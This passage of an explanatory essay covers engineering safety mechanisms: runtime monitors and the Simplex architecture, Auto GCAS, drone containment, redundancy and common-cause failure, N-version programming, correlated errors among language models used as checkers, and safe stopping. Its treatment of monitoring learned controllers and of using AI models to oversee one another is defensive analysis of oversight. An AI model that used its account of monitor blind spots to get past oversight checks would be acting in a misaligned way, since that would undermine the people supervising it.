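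A single coverage figure can also obscure which failures the monitor misses. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous failures are crashes and the other 10 per cent are plausible wrong outputs. The monitor catches 99.99 per cent of the crashes and 90 per cent of the wrong outputs. Overall coverage is 0.99, but wrong outputs make up about 99 per cent of the misses. If the manufacturer then eliminates every crash, dangerous failures become ten times rarer, and coverage drops to 0.90 even though the monitor has not changed. Undetected failures still occur about once per 100,000 hours, so the public is hardly any safer.

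Testers measure a monitor's coverage by deliberately causing failures and counting how many it catches. By the same reasoning as for failure-free hours, they need to inject 299 failures without a miss to claim coverage of 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 30,000 to claim 0.9999. The injected failures also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult for plausible wrong outputs because the worst are errors nobody has thought of.

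### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for catching failures with a simpler mechanism. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha, and Weiss and colleagues quote its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) says its original purpose was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines. Runtime assurance is the broader term for monitoring a complex controller in operation and overriding it when necessary.

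The design has three parts. An untrusted controller does the work and may be a neural network, a very complicated program or a human being. A trusted controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A monitor tracks the machine's state and selects which controller is in command.

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) bases the rule on two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which nothing has yet gone wrong. The safe set is smaller, and contains only the states from which the trusted controller can keep anything from ever going wrong. In the paper's example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes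 could stop it in time.

For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and maximum braking *a*, the constraint set is *d* ≥ 0 and the safe set is *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. If maximum braking is 8 metres per second squared, a car two feet from the wall is in the safe set only below about 7 miles per hour. At 100 miles per hour, it leaves the safe set 125 metres before the wall. A monitor that waits for visible danger therefore acts too late for the trusted controller to stop the car before the wall.

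*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a simple form of the switching rule. At each time step, the monitor predicts the state that the untrusted controller's command would produce. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the trusted controller's.

To prove that this works, suppose the machine starts in the safe set. A command that passes the check leaves it in the safe set one step later, and so does the trusted controller's command, by the definition of the set. The machine is therefore still in the safe set after every step. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, so the result holds whatever that controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace or retrain the untrusted controller without repeating the proof, which is especially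 useful for software that changes every few weeks. They still want some confidence in that controller and do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. On ice, *a* might be 2 instead of 8, and the car would need four times the distance to stop. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would switch much too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe ways to build such uncertainty into the model, which usually shrinks the safe set and makes the monitor intervene earlier.

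Finding the safe set is the hardest part for complicated machines. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but the methods scale badly and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the current state during operation and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill for a car, a circling flight path for an aeroplane, or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

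The monitor also has to decide when to hand control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does this once the system is safe and stable. If control returned as soon as the machine re-entered the safe set, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a machine unstable. Designers therefore set a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away, or require a person to approve the return.

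### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

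The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot, who was unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. It therefore did not need to detect that he was unconscious. If a collision is imminent, the system commands a roll to wings-level and a 5g pull at the last instant, which the pilot can override.

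Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers.

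These saves matter because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure, since a success rate also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the saves are strong evidence that a simple mechanism can rescue a machine whose controller has failed completely.

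Avoiding the ground also suits this method unusually well, because the ground does not move and surveyors have mapped it. The same recovery manoeuvre works almost everywhere, since the space above a diving aircraft is usually empty. A van in a town has to avoid moving obstacles that appear on no map, and there is no direction that is usually clear for it to escape into.

### Tests with learned controllers

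Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex with neural networks on two physical machines. Each machine had one computer divided into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network on an ordinary operating system, which the researchers treated as untrustworthy. The other part ran the monitor and the trusted controller, and only this part could send commands to the motors.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and rod into an instability index. An index below 1 meant the trusted controller could certainly restore balance. At 1, the monitor switched to the trusted controller, and it returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs were still arriving on time. When the researchers pushed the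 rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched, and the trusted controller restored balance.

The machine needed a new motor command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.976 milliseconds. Partly for lack of time, the researchers left out the one-step prediction on which the proof depends. The monitor checked only the current state, so a single bad command could in principle have carried the rod out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacted. The researchers acknowledge this and report that it never happened in extensive experiments. Their calculated region was also well inside the true one, which left a margin. This is decent evidence for a pendulum, but it comes from testing, and the guarantee that makes Simplex attractive no longer strictly applies.

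The second machine was a small wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through the laboratory's corridors. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, the monitor slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision.

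The rover's side safety margins are less reassuring. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and generous margins would have caused many unnecessary stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They justified this partly by the fact that the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. The trusted half of the design therefore depends on a property of the untrusted half, and the simulated attack removed that property. The rover still passed the test, but one successful run at double speed doesn't show that the smaller margins are sufficient.

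Work from 2026 applies the pattern to larger systems. In *GURU*, AI agents propose actions, a rules engine accepts or rejects them, and the fallback is a validated conventional algorithm, such as one that steers aircraft away from each other. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends Simplex as a practical addition to checks before deployment, because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In its scheme, the monitor's thresholds and list of known failures come from testing, so the monitor has the same gaps as the tests.

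### Limits that need no understanding of the component

Some protective measures restrict what a component can physically do, so they need no model of it and no judgement about its outputs. A slipping clutch limits how hard a robot arm can push, and a speed limiter limits how fast a vehicle can go, whatever the software commands. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the van from the start of this section would need about 1.2 metres to detect the fault, switch and stop, instead of 12.8. The limiter makes nearly every position on the road recoverable, but it also makes deliveries very slow and does not reduce the hazard of standing still in the wrong place.

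A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle may not cross. European drone rules combine geofences with control over who is underneath. For flights that carry more than minimal risk, operators can use a procedure called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). Its target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. The current text of SORA is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA.

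SORA treats a flight as either "in control" or in "loss of control", whatever the reason. This makes it easy to split the target into how often a drone loses control and how often that kills someone. If a drone loses control once in 10,000 hours, the target requires that fewer than one in a hundred such events kills someone. That would be hard to achieve over a crowd but is easy over an empty field, where a fairly unreliable drone can meet the target.

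The operator defines an operational volume, which is the space in which the drone will fly plus a margin for handling abnormal situations. This volume is surrounded by a ground risk buffer, an area where the drone may come down if control is lost. EASA (2023) describes a simple rule that makes the buffer as wide as the drone's maximum flight height, so a flight at 100 metres needs a 100-metre buffer. An operator who wants a different width has to account for wind, delays in the system and how the drone behaves when its parachute opens.

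The risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are in the area below. The lowest-risk option is to fly over a controlled ground area, where, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom explains, the operator makes sure that no uninvolved person is present. Keeping bystanders out creates a safe state, because cutting the motors and letting the drone fall is then an acceptable response to almost any failure.

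The remaining risk is that the drone flies away. SORA sets low, medium or high requirements for containment, depending on the drone, the population of the neighbouring area and whether a crowd has gathered within a kilometre. EASA's *Containment* requires a design in which no probable failure of the drone, or of any external system supporting it, leads to flight outside the operational volume. Satellite positioning is one such external system. A geofence that relies on it fails when it does, as the van's would have done, so the designer has to consider what happens when the signal is lost.

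SORA also shows how much harm a containment method can leave out. It counts deaths but not damage to critical infrastructure, which it leaves to a separate assessment with the organisations responsible. SORA would therefore not count the disruption if a drone landed on an empty railway line and stopped the trains. Keeping people off an area of ground also burdens whoever wanted to use it.

### Where the mechanism fails

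A monitor can only enforce a limit on something it can measure, such as height above the ground or distance to a wall. A simple monitor can't check whether a scan shows an early tumour; if it could, the hospital would not need the diagnostic model. Even for vehicles, the measurable part of safety may be too narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that existing monitors focus on immediate concerns such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the rest of the trip feasible. Without that check, a monitor could approve every step of a route that drains a van's battery before it reaches its destination.

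In other cases, there may be no recoverable state. Once the van's motor has failed on the rails, neither braking nor driving will help, and a drone that loses power above a crowd has nowhere harmless to fall. Whether a state is recoverable also depends on who or what carries out the recovery. In December 2020, an F-16 without the automatic system crashed at night in Michigan after its pilot lost his sense of which way was up. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) reconstructs a moment when the aircraft was diving at 45 degrees, 7,500 feet above sea level. An immediate 7g pull with the wings level would have ended the dive within about 2,000 feet. At 4g, the most the pilot appears to have pulled, it would have taken 3,500 to 4,000 feet. The dive then steepened and the pilot was killed.

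The same aircraft did have a simpler device meant to warn the pilot when he was about to run out of height. It used a radar altimeter on the underside of the fuselage, which could not track the ground at extreme angles. The investigators concluded that the aircraft was outside the altimeter's working range throughout the steep dive, so the pilot would have received no warning.

A monitor that shares a sensor with the component it watches has a similar weakness. If the van's receiver places it nine metres further from the rails than it is, a monitor that uses the same position will brake nine metres too late without detecting an error. The rover's monitor and neural network used the same laser scanner, so neither would have detected an obstacle that the scanner missed. A second sensor reduces this problem to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's, but designers often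 assume this independence too readily.

A technically sound monitor can still fail in practice because of false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. If a dangerous failure occurs once every 1,000 hours, the monitor makes 36 million checks and raises 36 false alarms for each dangerous failure. A fleet of forty vans in constant use would have a false stop about every 40 minutes. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce these stops, but it would also catch fewer dangerous failures.

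Designers of successful systems try to avoid nuisance activations. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for US Air Force fighters, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues say that a good runtime assurance system should be free of nuisance activations and that people should be able to switch it off. An off switch is sensible because a monitor can be wrong, but an irritated operator can easily use it to get the deliveries moving again. With the coverage and fallback figures used earlier, switching the monitor off for one hour in twenty raises the rate of unhandled failures from about 6 to about 11 per 100,000 hours.

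## Do extra backups make the whole safer?

The delivery van relies on one satellite receiver, and a single monitor watching that receiver can fail too. The usual remedy is to fit several of each, which engineers call redundancy. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), von Neumann showed how to combine parts that each go wrong fairly often into a machine that almost always gives the right answer. His method works only if each part's error rate is low enough and the errors are sufficiently independent, meaning that one part's error does not make another's more likely.

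### Two out of three

Suppose the van carries three receivers, and a voter passes on any position that at least two of them agree on. Each receiver fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two receivers fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The total probability of failure is therefore 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, about 34 times lower than for a single receiver. If *p* is above one half, the vote is more likely to fail than a single receiver.

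The voter can also fail. If it fails with probability *ε*, von Neumann gives the total probability of failure as *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³). A voter that fails one time in a thousand raises the van's figure from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the voter. To get round this, von Neumann replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires and read the bundle as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them carried a signal. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each giving a wrong result in 0.5 per cent of its operations. Running it for eight hours between errors would require bundles of about 14,000 wires, which he called impractical with the technology of the time.

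The designer also has to choose how many devices must agree before the system acts. In the earlier example, a fleet of forty vans with one monitor each had a false stop about every 40 minutes. If each van had three monitors and any one of them could stop it, the fleet would have a false stop about every 14 minutes, but a dangerous failure would get through only if all three missed it. If two monitors had to agree at the same check, false stops would drop to about one in 26 years, but two misses would be enough to let a failure through. If each monitor misses one failure in a hundred, requiring two to agree raises the chance of missing a failure from one in a million to three in ten thousand. All these figures assume that the monitors err independently, so they would not hold if low sun shone into all three cameras.

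### Failures with a shared cause

Three receivers of the same model would not have helped the van at the level crossing. The reflected signals would have caused much the same error in all three, so their readings would have agreed and the voter would have passed on the wrong position. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several parts fail that the designer had counted as separate.

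To include such failures in the calculation, suppose that a tenth of each receiver's failures come from causes that affect all three at once. The shared failures then have probability 0.001, and each receiver fails on its own with probability 0.009. The vote fails with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

This is four times the figure for independent failures, and the shared part accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Adding two more receivers hardly helps, as the table shows for *p* = 0.01.

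| Share of each unit's failures that affect all units | Three units, two must be right | Five units, three must be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10 per cent | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |

Dependent failures can even make three units worse than one. If the receivers fail only in pairs, and each pair is equally likely, the vote fails one and a half times as often as a single receiver.

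Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that a part's error probability stays the same whatever its inputs, history and surroundings. His design shuffled the wires in each bundle because errors that kept returning to the same part could build up. The van gains some independence by checking its satellite position against its wheel sensors, which the wagons do not affect.

### Twenty-seven programs

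Parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. In the late 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. Airbus used two versions in the A310 to control the wing slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

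*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. This is the same Leveson who later argued that safety is a property of the whole system. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared their outputs with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

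Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right result in 99 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two cases eight of them did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided about 127 times. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 where 2.33 would have been enough.

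About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can differ when a computer rounds the numbers. In another shared mistake, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs, so one lecturer's teaching didn't cause the shared failures. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same hard parts.

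The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, first author on the 2004 dependability vocabulary, and his former students. They argued that classroom programmers following a casual process had not tested N-version programming properly, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of those experiments had tested for independence. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had confirmed their result.

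The reply is convincing on independence but less accurate about how far the original paper went. Knight and Leveson wrote there that rejecting independence had been their only conclusion, but in the 1986 paper they had also suggested deferring use of the method in life-critical systems until more evidence was available.

Their data also give some support to the method's defenders. A single program failed in 0.0007 of cases on average, and a vote among three failed in 0.00004, about one seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed in about 0.000001 of cases. The usual formula, which assumes independence, therefore understated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

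One critic also objected that the experiment counted a vote as failed whenever most programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. When the two Gothenburg programs disagreed, the signals turned red, so different wrong answers were harmless there, but they would not be in a machine that has to keep working.

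Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the original specification but with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs, across different agents and languages, drew the wrong circle around three points.

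Voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But a single program, with 10,469 failures, caused more than half of the pool's failures, and almost any vote removes an outlier like that. The shared mistake was harder to remove, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many programmers make.

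Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that backups fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require.

### Do language models fail independently?

Companies now use one language model to check another, or ask several the same question and take the majority answer. The models come from different firms, but they are trained on overlapping text and in similar ways.

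*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but when two of them were both wrong, they were also more likely to match, even after the researchers allowed for company and size.

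Identical mistakes are particularly harmful to a vote, because they can form a majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting does not show which one.

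Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of model judges contains. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

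All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on clear questions. The pattern also held on a different kind of task, where the panel was right more than nine times in ten.

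Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the best available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3 per cent. No method that selects one of the models' answers, such as voting or sending each question to a chosen model, can be right on those problems. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on 17 problems, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 3 to 8 per cent.

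Other evidence supports voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the errors of mixed committees were independent enough for voting to work in practice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for measured diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, although on one the reduction was only about 0.2 per 100 questions. Comparisons with the "best single model" also slightly understate the value of voting, since the experimenter usually learns which model was best only after marking the answers.

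Results on computer code fall in between. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Programs failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest value allowed, and a backup matters most in unusual conditions. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The two studies measured different things, so it isn't clear whether better models will make better backups for one another.

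A firm choosing a second model to check its first might look for one from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. Both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

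If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 but halving one checker's error rate reduces it to 6.3 per cent, so improving accuracy helps more than increasing diversity here. Among the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but the rate of shared mistakes fell slightly under one method of reading the models' judgements and rose slightly under another.

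### When a backup counts

Chemical engineers have a stricter rule for counting a backup. Their method, layer of protection analysis, starts with an event that could cause an accident and lists the safeguards that might prevent the accident. In the guidebook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, requires a safeguard to meet three conditions to count as a layer. It must be effective, meaning that it can prevent the accident by itself and in time. It must be independent of the initial event and of every other layer counted. And it must be auditable, so that somebody can test it and check the records.

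Engineers normally credit a layer that meets these conditions with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. They usually credit an operator who responds to an alarm with a factor of 10, and may credit a well-maintained relief valve with 100. They can claim more for a dedicated shutdown system, but only with much stronger evidence about its design and testing.

Suppose a faulty level sensor would cause a tank to overfill once in ten years. An operator's response is assumed to make overfills 10 times rarer, and an independent shutdown valve 100 times rarer, so together they would reduce the rate to once in 10,000 years. But if the operator's alarm depends on the same faulty sensor, it won't sound, and even a skilled operator won't know to respond. Only the valve then reduces the rate, to once in 1,000 years.

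The parcel company's control room would not count as a layer of protection for the van on the rails, because nothing on its screen prompts anyone to call the railway. A second language model probably would not count either. In the example with two checkers that each accept 20 per cent of false claims, the second catches only about half of the false claims that the first accepts. It therefore reduces undetected errors by a factor of about 2, but a layer normally has to reduce them by a factor of 10 to count.

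Audits are required to catch backups that have broken without anyone noticing. If a standby device breaks on average once in ten years and engineers test it once a year, it will be out of order for about half a year in every ten, or 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent, but if nobody tests the device, it will eventually break and stay broken.

Redundancy inside a layer is still worthwhile. Three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote can make a shutdown system more reliable, but the whole system counts as one layer because its parts share so much.

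### How a backup can do harm

In the calculations so far, a backup either works or does nothing. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding one can make an organisation less safe. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001.

One reason extra backups may not make the whole safer is that each addition can also cause trouble. An extra guard might help the thieves. In 1966, a piece of metal came loose from a device that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. The metal blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. A second braking computer could stop the van on the rails by mistake.

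People also behave differently when they know there is a backup. If two inspectors would each catch 90 per cent of faults when working alone, together they should catch 99 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65 per cent, the pair catches 88 per cent, which is worse than one careful inspector. The 99 per cent figure comes from multiplying the inspectors' miss rates, which assumes that each stays as careful as when working alone. Two receivers meet that condition because neither performs worse when the other is added, but a second person reading the same scan may not.

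Sagan's third reason is that an organisation may use up its extra safety by taking greater risks. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, engineers warned against launching in the cold, because low temperatures stiffened the two rubber rings that sealed each joint of its booster rockets. The manufacturer's managers recommended launching and wrote that if the first ring did not seal, the second would, but the cold had affected both. A parcel company could make the same mistake by adding a monitor to its vans and then sending them over crossings it used to avoid.

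These are reasons to examine a backup, but they do not show that backups usually do harm. Auto GCAS is an added layer that has saved fighter pilots. It acts only at the last instant, so pilots have little reason to rely on it in ordinary flying. Sagan's argument is stronger when the backup is another person or department doing much the same job.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

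Sagan was drawing on an older argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though they may be rare, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways operators neither foresee nor understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Safety devices can prevent particular accidents, but they also add parts and connections, which makes new combinations of failures possible.

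Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where young and frequently changing crews land jets on a short, crowded deck with few serious accidents. Much of the redundancy there is human. Several people watch each landing and talk constantly over shared channels, and even the most junior sailor on deck may halt operations on seeing a danger. The crews train continually, and when the pace increases they can switch from following strict rank to relying on whoever knows most.

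Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of dangerous incidents, even though the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, which should have made it a good case for the Berkeley view. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to keep watch on the radar station there, so that commanders would have a second source of information if they lost contact with the base. Sagan argued that if the plane had hit the station and a bomb had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the loss for the start of a Soviet attack, which is the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to prevent.

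Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that his group had never promised accident-free operation and had only described how some organisations perform unusually well. His objection is fair, and it means the two positions conflict less than their labels suggest. Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a system with no accidents may just not have had one yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its work can't show how many others adopted the same practices and failed. Even the nuclear history allows both readings, since no American weapon detonated by accident.

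The carrier's redundancy is expensive and depends on conditions that a driverless van lacks. The people on deck serve under one command, train together every day and can hear one another. None of this is true of the parcel company, the railway and the ambulance service, and a company that bought vans to save on drivers is unlikely to pay for it. Giving everyone on deck the power to interrupt a landing also works because the pilot can fly round and try again, usually with a tanker aircraft nearby in case fuel runs low, whereas a van that has stopped on the rails can't make a second attempt.

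## When is stopping safe?

Most driverless vehicles stop when something goes wrong. For the delivery van considered alone, stopping is the cautious choice, because its software has lost its position and a stationary vehicle can't run anybody over. But if the van stops on a level crossing, it is in the path of a train. If a train passes every 30 minutes, moving the van takes 20 minutes, and nobody warns the signaller, there is a two in three chance that a train arrives before the van is moved.

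The van could instead creep the ten metres off the crossing using its cameras, which would take about seven seconds at a walking pace. It might hit a barrier or bump into a pedestrian, but that would probably do much less harm than a collision with a train. The safety of the larger system therefore limits how a component may fail. A rule written to protect the town would forbid the van to stop on the rails while it can still move, even though a rule written for the van alone would require it to brake.

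Airline pilots follow a rule of this kind at take-off. Before each flight they work out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, they brake. Above that speed, too little runway remains to stop, so they take off on the remaining power and return to land. The van could have a decision line just before the crossing. If it lost track of its position before the line, it would wait there. If this happened after the line, it would keep going until it was clear of the crossing.

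An airliner cannot stop in flight, and it can circle only until its fuel runs out.

It is unclear how a robot should stop while lifting a patient out of bed. Cutting its power may drop the patient, while locking its joints leaves the patient hanging until somebody comes, perhaps with a metal arm pressing on the ribs. Lowering the patient gently would be best, but it requires the motors and software that have just shown a fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, concludes that no response is safe in every situation, and that stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching a person. Designers therefore have to work out a safe way to end each task.

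### The minimal risk condition

*J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering association SAE International, defines the minimal risk condition, the stopped state that a failing automated vehicle is meant to reach. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A note adds that the vehicle may stop in its current travel path, leave the traffic lanes or return to a depot, depending on what has failed and on the conditions.

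The definition sets no limit on the remaining risk, and it mentions only crashes, so a delayed ambulance doesn't count. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) divides such stops into "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path", and points out that J3016 gives no criteria for when either is acceptable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope.

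In practice, how a car stops depends on what still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions in five "degraded states", which it included in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a trivial malfunction finished its shift, and one with a tolerable malfunction finished its trip and returned to base. A car with a more serious malfunction pulled over at the roadside. A car that had lost part of its main driving function slowed down while steering away from dangerous places such as intersections, and one that had lost all of that function stopped in its lane.

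### Smith's floor

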